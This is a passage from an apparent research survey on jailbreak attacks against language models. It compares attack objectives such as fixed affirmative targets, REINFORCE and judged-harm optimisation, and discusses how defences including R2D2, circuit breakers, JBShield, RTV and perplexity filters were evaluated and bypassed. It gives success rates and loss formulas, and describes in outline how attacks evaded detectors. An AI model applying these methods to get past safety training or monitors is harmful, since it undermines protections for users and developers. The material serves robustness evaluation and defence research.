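In an experiment on Llama 3, adding one randomly sampled reply to the affirmative prefix left the success rate almost unchanged, at about 35%. Once the attack also kept the most probable harmful reply it had found so far, the rate rose to 56%. Including the model's single most probable reply at each step brought it to 73%. The gain came from targeting harmful replies that the model itself had produced, many of which looked nothing like T. In some successful attacks the model refused in its opening sentences and then gave the answer anyway, and a search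 for "Sure, here is" would not reward such a reply.

Geisler and colleagues also replaced GCG's gradient-guided changes with random ones and used the new objective only to pick the best candidate. This random search beat ordinary GCG by a large margin, so a better objective can matter more than a stronger search. An evaluator with little computing power may therefore gain more from changing the objective than from running GCG for longer.

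The new objective takes more computation per step because the attack has to generate replies, send them to a judge and compare the candidate prompts against several replies instead of one short target. To see whether this explained the gain, Geisler and colleagues let ordinary GCG run for 5,000 steps, ten times the default, on 50 of the requests. On Llama 3, REINFORCE was still ahead for most running times. This partly answers the objection that the gain comes from extra computation, but they scored the test with the same judge that guided the attack.

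### Errors by the judge

Judge errors are a serious problem for the whole comparison because they tend to inflate the number of successful attacks. Zhu and colleagues compared three public judges with their own labels of the 800 replies: the HarmBench judge, the JailbreakBench judge and StrongREJECT, which was designed to avoid crediting empty jailbreaks. All three counted too many successes on the newer models. On Gemma 2, people found about 10% of the attacks successful, while the judges' estimates reached nearly 40%.

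The judges' errors were concentrated in the incomplete and unfaithful replies, and none involved direct refusals. The HarmBench judge agreed with the human labels on 93.5% of replies from Llama 2 but only 76% of those from Gemma 2. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers built these judges on replies from older models, which mostly either refused or complied.

A judge that overcounts successful attacks makes a model look less robust, while a fixed target makes it look more robust, so the two errors can partly cancel. In the whole-prompt test on Llama 3, the usual target had a success rate of 38% under the JailbreakBench judge and 14% under the stricter judge that Zhu and colleagues wrote. With the selected target, the two judges nearly agreed, at 82% and 80%. The measured effect of changing the target was therefore 44 percentage points under the JailbreakBench judge and 65 under the stricter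 one, mainly because the JailbreakBench judge counted harmless replies as successes for the usual target. Replacing only the judge would have made the model look safer and the evaluation less accurate.

Studies also define success differently. Zhu and colleagues did not count unrealistic instructions as successes, and still noted that no reply contained materially harmful information unavailable elsewhere on the internet. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label replies by whether the model complied, even if the instructions would have failed in practice. The gap between the objectives could look quite different under that looser standard.

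*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the largest comparison of judges with human labels in this debate, with 6,642 labels covering 100 HarmBench requests, four open models and five kinds of attack. Four widely used judges performed, on average, only slightly better than chance. The test was unusually hard, though. People labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful, so ordinary refusals, which are easy to judge, were left out. For the comparison of models and attacks, the researchers also balanced the set so that half the replies really were harmful. The result shows that judges are poor at telling real jailbreaks from convincing failures, but not that they are wrong about half of all replies. The test also can't measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

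The study also sorts attacks by how much they might exploit a judge's mistakes, and it counts GCG as safe in this respect. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that the judge scores highest, so it may find the judge's mistakes through repetition alone. The study reports that it disproportionately did so. REINFORCE is most clearly at risk of fooling the judge, since it optimises the judge's score directly.

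If that were the whole explanation for REINFORCE's success, the gap from the affirmative prefix would not be evidence about robustness. Two results make this unlikely. First, the success rate still rose in the second attack by Geisler and colleagues, which searched with a different judge. It went from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 and from 54% to 84% on the larger Gemma model. Both judges came from HarmBench and may make the same mistakes, so this check is weaker than a human one. Second, Zhu and colleagues obtained gains of similar size with a search that optimised a fixed string and used no judge. Their judge affected only which string the search started with.

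### Renewing the target during the search

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* introduces an attack that updates its target using the model's own replies, and reports that it did better than REINFORCE. The paper compares the new attack with others on 100 AdvBench requests, with 300 optimisation steps each. The table below gives success rates in percent. It includes COLD-Attack, which has a fixed target and whose search algorithm the new attack uses by default.

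| Attack | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, usual target | 42 | 27 | 19 | 22 |
| GCG, targets selected by AdvPrefix | 25 | 33 | 21 | 37 |
| COLD-Attack, fixed target | 35 | 51 | 13 | 89 |
| REINFORCE | 27 | 54 | 64 | 65 |
| Dynamic target | 100 | 98 | 98 | 99 |

REINFORCE averaged 52.5%, roughly double GCG's average, and the dynamic target averaged 98.8%, which the accompanying text rounds up to 100%. But on Llama 3, where Geisler and colleagues had reported the doubling, both REINFORCE and the selected targets of Zhu and colleagues did worse than plain GCG.

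This reversal is hard to explain. The 300-step limit is shorter than the 500 steps REINFORCE had in its original test and the 1,000 Zhu and colleagues used, and an objective that needs time to find harmful replies may suffer more from a shorter run. The scoring was also strict, with a language model rating each reply on harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and the absence of refusal. Yet GCG's result on Llama 3 was higher here than the 35% that Geisler and colleagues measured, while its result on Vicuna fell from 86% to 27%. The two evaluations differ in so many ways that neither shows how large the gap is on Llama 3 in general.

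The comparison with the dynamic target isn't equal either. The budget counts optimisation steps but not the replies that the new method samples and scores before each round of ten steps. The same scorer chooses the targets and decides whether the attack succeeded. The method also varies the length of its suffix and uses a different search algorithm from GCG. COLD-Attack, the closer comparison, averaged 47%. Much of the rise from 47% to almost 99% probably comes from the changing target, but the flexible suffix must account for some of it.

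The new method completed the test on Llama 3 in 3.7 hours, compared with 16.1 hours for GCG. The table of running times leaves out REINFORCE, so the comparison between the new method and REINFORCE is matched in steps but not in computation.

A defence can look much more robust when GCG is the only attack used to test it. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded on 2% of requests against SmoothLLM, 12% when another model paraphrased each prompt, and none when a filter blocked improbable text. The dynamic-target attack succeeded on 99%, 98% and 87%, respectively. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* attributes this mainly to its short, fluent suffixes, which survive rewording and are probable enough to pass a filter. The target string may have had little to do with it, so an evaluator shouldn't attribute the entire gap to the choice of objective.

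### Tests on newer models

The same paper also ran its attack on 40 open models from 12 families, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and reports success on every request for every model. This perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test had no limit on the number of rounds and stopped at the first reply that passed the scorer. A scorer that sometimes passes harmless replies will eventually record a success under those conditions. If it wrongly passed 2% of harmless replies, it would pass at least one of 30 such replies 45% of the time, and at least one of 65, the average number of rounds GPT-OSS-20B needed, about 73% of the time.

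The attack needed about two rounds on average on Llama 3 8B, too few for accumulated mistakes to matter much. On GPT-OSS-20B the median was 31, so about half of the requests would have looked safe under a 30-round limit. On 30 of the 40 models, at least one request needed more than 30 rounds. Limiting the number of rounds can therefore overstate robustness even when the attack has a good objective.

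*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) compares its attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), with GCG and inpainting, and includes newer defences. IHO trains a language model to write attack prompts, using a judge's scores of the target model's replies to decide which prompts the attacker should learn from. It needs no gradients from the target model and has no target string. Inpainting gives a language model the desired affirmative reply and has it fill in a prompt that would lead to that reply. Each attack could draw up to 512 replies per request, and the table shows the percentage of 60 requests for which at least one reply scored above 0.8 on StrongREJECT.

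| Model | GCG, affirmative prefix | Inpainting, affirmative reply | IHO, judged harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85 | 68 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68 | 57 | 88 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53 | 58 | 73 |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers | 0 | 32 | 62 |
| Llama 3 with latent adversarial training | 10 | 17 | 55 |
| Llama 3 with continuous adversarial training | 2 | 12 | 57 |

The last two defences train the model against perturbations to its internal representations rather than to the prompt text. GCG fell short of IHO by 2 to 20 points on the undefended models and by 45 to 62 points on the defended ones. GCG with a fixed target was thus least reliable on the defended models, where an evaluator most needs a reliable attack. On 40 requests that IHO had not seen in training, it succeeded 72% of the time against circuit breakers and GCG never did, so the gap did not come from IHO having practised on the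 same requests.

The table doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the target string. Inpainting also uses an affirmative reply, yet it succeeded on 32% of requests against circuit breakers, where GCG succeeded on none, so about half of the gap appears even when the attack keeps a target. An attack without a target string can also be as misleading as GCG if its search is weak. PAIR, in which one language model rewrites the prompt after reading the other model's replies, has no fixed target and reached only 5% against circuit breakers with the same 512-reply budget. Best-of-N also reached 5%.

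GCG's objective was also of some use in these tests. *All you need to break LLMs* cites work by Beyer and colleagues in which GCG was one of the few jailbreak attacks that made harmful replies more probable as it optimised. In the paper's own run on Qwen2.5 7B, GCG's progress levelled off early, while the scores of IHO's replies kept rising. These results seem to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that a lower loss brought no more success, but the models and the definition of success were different. Qwen2.5 7B probably complies more often once it has begun to agree, in which case a prefix loss is a tolerable guide, at least early in the run.

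IHO learns from StrongREJECT, which also scores it, so one of the researchers labelled a sample of the replies that StrongREJECT had marked as harmful, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. StrongREJECT's success rates were up to 213% too high, or about three times the corrected rate. The correction lowered success rates most sharply on the model with circuit breakers, but IHO's remained well above inpainting's.

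The correction itself deserves some caution. From the human labels, the researchers estimated p, the probability that a reply marked as harmful really is. If a request had K such replies, they took the probability of at least one real success to be:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 1/3 and ten marked replies, this gives 98%. The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes on a request are independent, but they may not be. An attacker that has found one way to fool the judge can use it again, so all ten replies could be wrong for the same reason. A corrected rate may still be too high, and a single annotator is weak evidence for p.

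For a test closer to real use, the researchers attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model served through an interface with an undisclosed content classifier. With 128 attempts per request, inpainting succeeded on 27.5% of requests. IHO reached 85% when trained on GLM-5.3-Flash itself and 92.5% when trained on Qwen2.5 32B. The researchers could not run GCG because the service does not expose gradients. They had planned to include OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments despite a research grant for such testing, and they left out Anthropic's models for similar reasons. The measured gap between a fixed target string and judged harm therefore comes from open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and an evaluator of a leading closed model has to estimate the gap from those.

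## May a defence assume which objective the attacker will use?

These gaps would matter little in practice if attackers always aimed for an affirmative prefix. A developer who builds or tests a defence only against that objective in effect assumes they will. The argument against this assumption has five premises.

1. The attacker chooses the objective and runs the search in private. The defender sees only the prompts that come out of it.
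2. The defender can limit the attacker's access and number of queries, but not what the attacker computes from the replies or from another model.
3. A model receives only the text of a prompt, so a prompt that draws a harmful reply does so whichever objective led the attacker to it.
4. The developer claims that the defence prevents harmful replies, and not only replies that open in a certain way.
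5. An attacker whose objective stops working will try another if it is affordable.

If all five hold, a defence that works against only one objective prevents harmful replies only while attackers keep to that objective.

Attackers choose their objective in private. Limits on access rule out some searches, but they don't determine the objective, because an attacker can search on one model and use the result on another. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) could not run their search on Anthropic's Claude models, which did not return word probabilities, so they ran it on GPT-4 and reused the result. It worked on 98% of requests to Claude 3 Haiku and on none to Claude 3 Opus, both released in 2024. The transfer was unreliable, but the researchers still chose what to optimise.

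A claim that a defence resists attacks using one particular objective is hard to refute, because the model receives only text. Nobody can tell from a prompt which objective produced it, since a long search for a prompt that elicits "Sure, here is" could in principle produce almost any text. The developer could therefore dismiss nearly any successful prompt as out of scope. By contrast, when a threat model for images limits the size of the change, anyone can measure whether a given picture is within the limit.

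A defender can more easily dispute the last two premises. They may claim something weaker than protection from harmful replies, or may show that other objectives take the attacker much more effort.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and call the opposite approach security through obscurity. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret, even when attackers have only black-box access.

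Kerckhoffs's principle is about what the defender keeps secret, but it also bears on assumptions about the attacker's objective. Suppose a provider has trained a model to resist searches for an affirmative prefix and expects attackers to keep using them. If the attackers don't know about the training, the provider is relying on the secrecy of the design. If they do know, they have no reason to keep using an objective that the defence handles.

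Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that a defence draws afresh for each input meet both conditions. But an attacker can discover that a model resists only one objective by trying an ordinary GCG suffix and then a different attack, and the provider can't change this without retraining the model, so it doesn't count as such a secret.

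Adaptive attacks broke more than 50 published defences in earlier research on classifiers. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame obscurity for many of those failures. They doubt that outside researchers will re-test language models as thoroughly, because the models are expensive to run and adaptive attacks take a lot of human effort. If they are right, a defence against one objective could go unbroken for years because nobody has tried another.

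Closed models make this harder to judge. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 worked on several commercial models, and some providers soon updated their models to resist them. Schwinn and colleagues say it is still unclear whether those updates made the models more robust in general or the resistance depends on obscurity.

### R2D2 and training against GCG

*HarmBench* (Mazeika et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name and a defence called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). R2D2 is a form of adversarial training, in which the developer attacks a model during training and teaches it to resist whatever the attack finds. Mazeika and colleagues used R2D2 to train Mistral 7B, an open model, against GCG attacks.

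GCG needed about 20 minutes to produce one prompt, far too long to start afresh at every training step. The researchers therefore kept a pool of 180 prompts, each paired with a target string. Before each update to the model, GCG improved eight of them by five steps. Every 50 updates, the researchers reset a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The model then learned from two losses on the improved prompts:

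away loss = −log(1 − p(T | P))

toward loss = −log p(refusal | P)

Here T is the target string, P is the attack prompt, and "refusal" is one fixed refusal text. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, kept the model useful.

The away loss depends only on the probability of T. The loss is 0.69 when p(T | P) is 0.5 and falls to 0.01 when p(T | P) is 0.01, so once T is unlikely it has almost no further effect, even if the model would give a harmful reply with another opening. The toward loss discourages every reply other than the refusal, but only for prompts in the pool, which GCG had optimised to elicit T. R2D2 therefore depended on the attacker's objective through both the string it made unlikely and the prompts it learned to refuse.

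GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% for the 7B version of Llama 2 and 30.2% for the 13B version, and it could no longer reach a low loss. R2D2 also lowered the success rate of every other attack in the comparison, but by less for attacks that did not resemble GCG. *HarmBench* suggests that developers may need to train against several different attacks to get robustness that generalises.

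Andriushchenko and colleagues re-tested the model. The table shows their results below the earlier ones. TAP is a version of PAIR that explores a tree of rewritten prompts.

| Source | Attack on R2D2 | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* | GCG, affirmative target | 6 |
| *HarmBench* | PAIR | 48 |
| *HarmBench* | TAP | 61 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Their standard template | 8 |
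| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Standard template and a search for the usual opening word | 12 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Prompt with a different structure | 90 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Prompt with a different structure and a search for a different opening word | 100 |

The two sets of figures used different requests and judges, so the jump from 6% to 100% reflects several changes. The last four rows are comparable with one another because they use the same 50 AdvBench requests and count an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the reply the highest possible score. Within those rows, the success rate rose from 12% to 100%.

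A different target string can't explain most of that rise, because the new prompt reached 90% before any search. The search for a new opening word added only the last ten points. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the prompt because R2D2's training had covered one structure, a request followed by a suffix. The same prompt worked less well on other models, including Llama 2, which suggests that the training left a weakness specific to R2D2. The final attack still used a target string, but not the one R2D2's developers had prepared for.

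R2D2 also shows that abandoning an objective can take an attacker little effort. GCG tests a huge number of candidate suffixes for each request, while someone had to design the new prompt only once for this model and could then insert each request into it.

### Circuit breakers and a stronger search for the same target

Adversarial training counters particular attacks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed circuit breakers as an alternative in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They claim in the abstract that the method works "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks".

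One experiment prefilled a harmful reply and compared the activations of Llama 3 8B with and without circuit breakers. The activations began to differ sharply partway through the prefilled text, before the model had written anything itself. The defence therefore responded to the content of the reply and did not need to recognise the attack. Its design, at least, does not depend on the attacker's objective.

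The evaluation of circuit breakers underestimated how vulnerable the defence was. In one test, the attacker could change the input's embeddings directly, which gives the search much more freedom than typed text does. This attack succeeded on 15.7% and 9.6% of requests to the two models that the developers released. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) kept the target string but changed the optimiser, the starting text and the number of replies sampled. With these changes, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests to both models.

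This is evidence about the search, not the objective. It supports Schwinn and colleagues' view that attacks on language models are weak mainly because their optimisation algorithms are weak. But the objective matters too, since REINFORCE succeeded on 23% of requests to a model with circuit breakers, while GCG succeeded on 2%. An evaluator can underestimate an attacker by using a weak search or a weak objective, and fixing one doesn't fix the other.

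The better search may not account for all of the increase to 100%, because the number of sampled replies also affects the success rate. Schwinn and Geisler describe the threat model as unrealistically strong. Changing embeddings requires the model's weights, and the results need not correspond to any text that a user could type. Their result refutes the claim of robustness to embedding attacks, but it is little evidence of how the defence would fare against someone who types prompts into a chat window.

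An evaluator might spot a weak test of a defence by checking whether an attack with no limits succeeds. In image research, an attacker who can change a picture without limit should always win, because they can replace it with another. If such an attack fails, something is probably wrong with the attack. Schwinn and colleagues say this check is hard to apply to typed prompts, where even unlimited automated searches often fail. An attack on embeddings is closer to the image case, so a success rate of 9.6% for an attacker with that much freedom was already a reason to doubt the attack.

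### JBShield and an objective without a target string

JBShield looks for jailbreaks in the model's activations. It gives each prompt a "toxic" score and a "jailbreak" score, and flags the prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. The JBShield paper reports a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B for GCG-based attacks whose objective was changed to weaken the toxic signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal.

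Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, point out that JBShield's developers neither described the modified objective in detail nor published code for it. Other researchers therefore can't tell which attacks the 0% covers. In Derya and Sunar's tests, GCG with its usual target string did not produce suffixes that evaded JBShield, which fits the original result.

Derya and Sunar then removed the target string but kept GCG's method of swapping tokens. Their new objectives measured signals inside the model instead of the probability of a text. They tried three kinds, each in several configurations.

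| What the objective rewarded | Configurations | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | 5 | 1.0 to 6.1 |
| Weaker detector signals | 6 | 0 to 50.0 |
| Less refusal and a weaker toxic signal | 5 | 40.6 to 53.4 |

Suffixes that only reduced refusal were easy to find, but JBShield flagged nearly all of them. In the best configuration, suffixes that only weakened the detector's signals all escaped detection, but half of them did not draw a harmful reply. The combined objective averaged 46.2%. It never suppressed the jailbreak signal, but keeping the toxic signal low was enough because JBShield flags a prompt only when it detects both.

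The six configurations of the detector-only objective used the same formula and differed only in how much weight they gave each signal, yet their success rates ranged from 0% to 50%. A developer who tried only a configuration that scored 0% could honestly report that an adaptive attack had failed completely. Evaluators therefore have to look for a good objective among those that target the defence.

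The average of 46.2% counts only the requests for which the search produced a suffix, which were between 88 and 96 of the 100 in each configuration. Over all 500 attempts, the success rate was about 43%. JBShield also has a second stage, which steers the model back towards safe behaviour after detecting a signal. With that stage running, the success rate was between 23.5% and 30.7%.

To check whether the result depended on the detector's settings, Derya and Sunar recalibrated it with between 10 and 50 examples and repeated the attack each time. Between 43.6% and 64.1% of the suffixes succeeded, so the weakness seems to come from the design and not from one set of thresholds.

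JBShield gives clearer evidence about the objective than R2D2 or circuit breakers, because the researchers kept GCG's search method and changed its objective. However, they gave the attacker full access to the weights and the detector's settings, and they tested only one model, from 2024. An attacker limited to a chat window could not run this search on the model directly.

### Claiming less

A developer can avoid the argument by making a narrower claim. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) does this for a defence that rewrites every prompt before the model receives it. A fixed rule inserts punctuation at certain positions, which tends to disrupt jailbreaks while leaving ordinary questions readable. The paper describes three attackers, who differ in what they know.

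| Attacker | Knowledge of the defence | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Defence-unaware | Doesn't know that there is one | Yes |
| Defence-aware | Knows that a defence acts on the prompt, but not the rule | No |
| Rule-aware | Knows the exact rule and can optimise against it | No |

Reš and colleagues state that they do not claim robustness against the rule-aware attacker. To test their defence against the defence-unaware attacker, they applied 22 known kinds of attack to 1,120 harmful requests and sent the results to 33 open models. A judge rated each reply from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance. The defence reduced the share of replies rated 8 or higher from 49.8% to 26.9%. The average score on harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35, but these were all short questions from Quora.

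This claim limits the attacker's knowledge but not their objective. The 22 attacks include gradient-based searches, ciphers and prompts written by another language model, so their objectives vary widely and some have none. Many real attackers also have limited knowledge, but probably few would keep optimising for "Sure, here is" after it had stopped working.

Carlini and colleagues are stricter. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and call a defence's success against one "an absolute bare-minimum". Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against it. They later asked other researchers not to cite that study in support of this threat model.

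Their conditions for a legitimate secret are also a problem for AlcaTRAz. The rule came from an evolutionary search that tested 50 candidate rules on 230 prompts in each of 105 generations, which required about 1.2 million replies, each scored by a judge. A provider whose rule leaked therefore could not replace it as easily as a cryptographic key. Reš and colleagues also illustrate the learned rule in their paper, so anyone who deploys that version has to expect attackers who know the rule. They call the defence-aware attacker realistic but did not test one. Their evidence supports using AlcaTRAz as one layer among several, as they recommend.

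### Making the attacker pay more

A developer can also accept that attackers will change their objective, but argue that the change will take a lot of effort. Derya and Sunar make this argument for Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), their proposed successor to JBShield. RTV measures the refusal signal at the last five tokens of the prompt in each of three layers of the model, which gives 15 numbers. It flags a prompt if these numbers look unlike those of both ordinary harmless prompts and undisguised harmful ones. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of such unmodified prompts by mistake, it caught all 164 attack prompts that they made to beat JBShield. At 1%, it caught 133.

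They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works, using two new objectives on 100 requests each. The better objective succeeded on 7% of requests and took 514.5 steps on average, compared with 39.6 for the attack on JBShield. Their claim that attackers get a 7% success rate with 13 times as many steps comes from these results.

The factor of 13 mostly reflects the 600-step limit on every search, which meant the ratio could not have exceeded about 15, however hard RTV was to beat. The attack on JBShield needed about 74 steps per successful jailbreak and the attack on RTV about 7,350, roughly a hundred times as many. A longer search might have succeeded against RTV on more requests, but the successful runs took only 181 steps on average. That fits the explanation that a few requests are easy and the rest conflict with what RTV measures. An attack with a better objective could still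 succeed on more requests.

An attacker will use whichever working method takes the least effort. If one objective takes 1 unit of effort and another takes 3, a defence that raises the first to 100 only raises the attacker's effort to 3, because the attacker can switch objectives. RTV caught only 58% of 50 prompts made with PAIR, which needs no access to the weights, while JBShield caught 77%. Not every prompt that escapes detection draws a harmful reply, but PAIR may well take less effort to get past RTV than either of the new objectives.

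The 7% also comes from RTV's designers. They tried three kinds of objective before finding a strong attack on JBShield, and two against their own defence. JBShield's developers had also tested their own defence with an adaptive attack, and reported 0%. RTV may be much stronger, but the evidence is again the developers' test of their own defence, and it covers only Llama 3 8B.

A defence is still useful if it only makes attacks take more time or compute. Someone with a few hours and one graphics card may give up at 600 steps, and a provider has more time to notice a longer attack on its own service. The developer should present the result as the time or compute an attack needs, and state the best attack found, its budget and its success rate so that other researchers can test whether a faster or less compute-intensive attack exists.

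### What an attacker who ignores the defence can refute

An attacker who knows the defence can always use the same prompts as one who doesn't. An adaptive attacker's best success rate is therefore at least as high as that of an attacker with ready-made prompts:

best ASR(adaptive) ≥ ASR(ready-made)

A defence that fails against old prompts also fails against anyone who designs new ones for it, since they can still use the old ones. With AlcaTRAz, 26.9% of replies still scored 8 or higher, so an attacker who knows the rule could expect at least that rate on the same requests and models.

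*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) uses this logic to audit six input-side defences. The researchers collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models, without adapting any prompt to a defence. The prompts read like ordinary text and use role-play, invented personas or several harmless-looking turns. For each defence, the researchers identified the condition it relies on and worked out what pattern to expect in the data if the prompts violated it.

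A perplexity filter blocks prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. It works against GCG because nearly 90% of GCG's prompts are extremely improbable, but it flagged none of the public prompts in 3,000 tests. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and checks whether what remains is recognisably harmful. The attack success rate stayed exactly the same however many tokens it deleted, as expected when there is no suffix to remove. Randomly changing characters, the method behind SmoothLLM, raised the success rate.

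A monitor that follows a whole conversation did not flag 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks. This result is less certain because the monitor's original design did not specify how to combine evidence from different turns, so Pratap and colleagues chose the rule themselves.

None of these defences specifies the objective that the attacker must use, but the perplexity filter and Erase-and-Check rely on traits that GCG's search leaves in a prompt, such as improbable text or a suffix that the defence can cut off. A developer can thus assume a particular kind of attack without mentioning a target string. The filter's developers limited their claim to statistically unusual prompts, so the audit does not refute it, but it does refute any provider's claim that the filter protects against jailbreaks in general.

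## Which limits on the attacker may a defence assume?

A defender can't restrict attackers to objectives that depend on a target string, because attackers choose their objectives in private. A provider can enforce some other limits without the attacker's cooperation. It can read every prompt and keep a log for every account, so it can often tell when someone has exceeded a limit and stop them.

| Limit | How a provider can enforce it | What the limit doesn't stop |
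|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Reject longer prompts | Short attacks |
| Number of queries | Cap them per account | Searches on another model, or through several accounts |
| Access | Withhold weights and word probabilities, forbid prefilling | Attacks prepared on surrogate models |
| Unusual text | Score each prompt and block improbable ones | Attacks written in ordinary language |
| Computing power | Can't | Any search on the attacker's own machines |
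| Objective | Can't | Any other objective |

The length cap, the query counter and the filter are part of the service around a model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without these limits. A claim that relies on them therefore applies only to the provider's own service.

### A limit on how unusual the text may be

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) builds a threat model around the fourth row of the table. The attacker gets a single turn of chat, can't prefill the reply, and can't remove a system prompt that tells the model to be safe. The attacker may use the model's weights, but the prompt has to look like text that people might plausibly write.

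To define "plausibly", they counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and Reddit posts. An N-gram model predicts each token from the N − 1 tokens before it, so a model built on pairs has N = 2. The probability that token w follows token v is:

P(w | v) = count(v, w) / count(v)

They add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the data gets a tiny probability instead of zero. They then score the prompt in windows of eight tokens, each of which contains seven pairs:

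perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

A perplexity of 1,000 means that the pairs were, on average, as surprising as a one-in-a-thousand event. The filter rejects a prompt if the perplexity of any window reaches 38,276, and 99.9% of windows from ordinary text stay below that threshold. If six of the seven pairs in a window each have a probability of one in a thousand and the other has a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity is about 7,200 and the window passes. If two of the seven have a probability of one in a billion, it is about 52,000 and the window fails.

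The score doesn't depend on the model under attack, because the counts come from a fixed body of text. Earlier perplexity filters took their probabilities from a language model, often the one under attack. Such a filter may allow a prompt for one model and reject it for another, so the two models' success rates are measured under different limits on the attacker. Looking up counts in a table also takes little compute, and anyone can check which pair caused a rejection.

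Boreiko and colleagues also report how much computation each attack uses, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × tokens processed × number of model parameters

An attack's compute is the total number of operations across every model it uses, including any that writes prompts or judges replies. Passing 100 tokens through a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 1.4 trillion operations on any hardware. Computing gradients adds about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

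This measure makes attacks comparable, but a provider can't impose it as a limit. It also ignores work done before the attack begins. A jailbreak copied from a website counts as zero FLOPs, and two of the attacks they tested start from ready-made text without counting the computation used to produce it. They answer that ready-made prompts soon become less useful because developers patch newer models. This is less reassuring for open models, since people can keep using the old version, and some of the public prompts that Pratap and colleagues collected still worked on such models.

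They tested five attacks on 300 HarmBench requests and ten open models from 2023 and 2024. PRS, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, combines a template with a random search. AutoDAN evolves fluent text placed before the request, and BEAST extends the request with likely next tokens. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
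|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 1 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The paper prints an average of 9% for unchanged GCG under the filter, but its figures for the ten models average 0.9%.

Testing only unchanged attacks would have made the filter seem to stop the two strongest ones almost completely. The adapted versions make only changes that keep the prompt's perplexity under the threshold, and they recovered most of the lost success. On Llama 2 7B, the perplexity of PRS suffixes fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the threshold. PRS and GCG still did better than the three attacks designed to produce fluent text.

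A stricter threshold would stop more attacks. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered it until only 95% of ordinary windows passed, PRS had trouble exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B in a test with 50 requests. But a stricter threshold would also reject more prompts from ordinary users, and even the lenient one rejected 0.3% of the HarmBench requests in English, 29% of their German translations and 69% of the Finnish ones. The researchers consider this reasonable for a filter built on mostly English text, but a provider with Finnish customers could hardly use it. The filter did pass 99.9% of a separate set of ordinary prompts, though these averaged only 30 tokens. A long document contains many more windows, any one of which can trigger a rejection.

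PRS succeeded on 62% of 50 requests to Llama 2 under both this filter and one based on the attacked model's own probabilities, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the model-based one. An evaluator with a fixed computing budget could therefore run out and mistakenly report that the model-based filter was more secure. Boreiko and colleagues prefer a limit that takes little computation to test against, so that a low success rate is more likely to reflect robustness.

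The threat model restricts the attacker's text but not the attacker's objective, although the two strongest attacks still searched for prompts that elicit an affirmative opening. This matters for Gemma 7B, where PRS succeeded on only 45% of requests under the filter, the lowest rate among the ten models. The search quickly made the target word likely, but the model often refused immediately after writing it. An attack that optimised for judged harm might do better, and the threat model would allow it.

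### A guarantee for every suffix up to a set length

The results so far are upper bounds on robustness, which a better attack could lower. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, offer a proof for Erase-and-Check, one of the defences that Pratap and colleagues later audited. It relies on a safety filter that classifies a text as harmful or safe, and it works as follows:

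1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, then delete the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the prompt is a harmful request G followed by a suffix S of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly G, with the whole suffix gone. If the filter flags G on its own, the defence must reject the full prompt. Over any set of requests:

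share of attacked prompts rejected ≥ share of bare requests the filter flags

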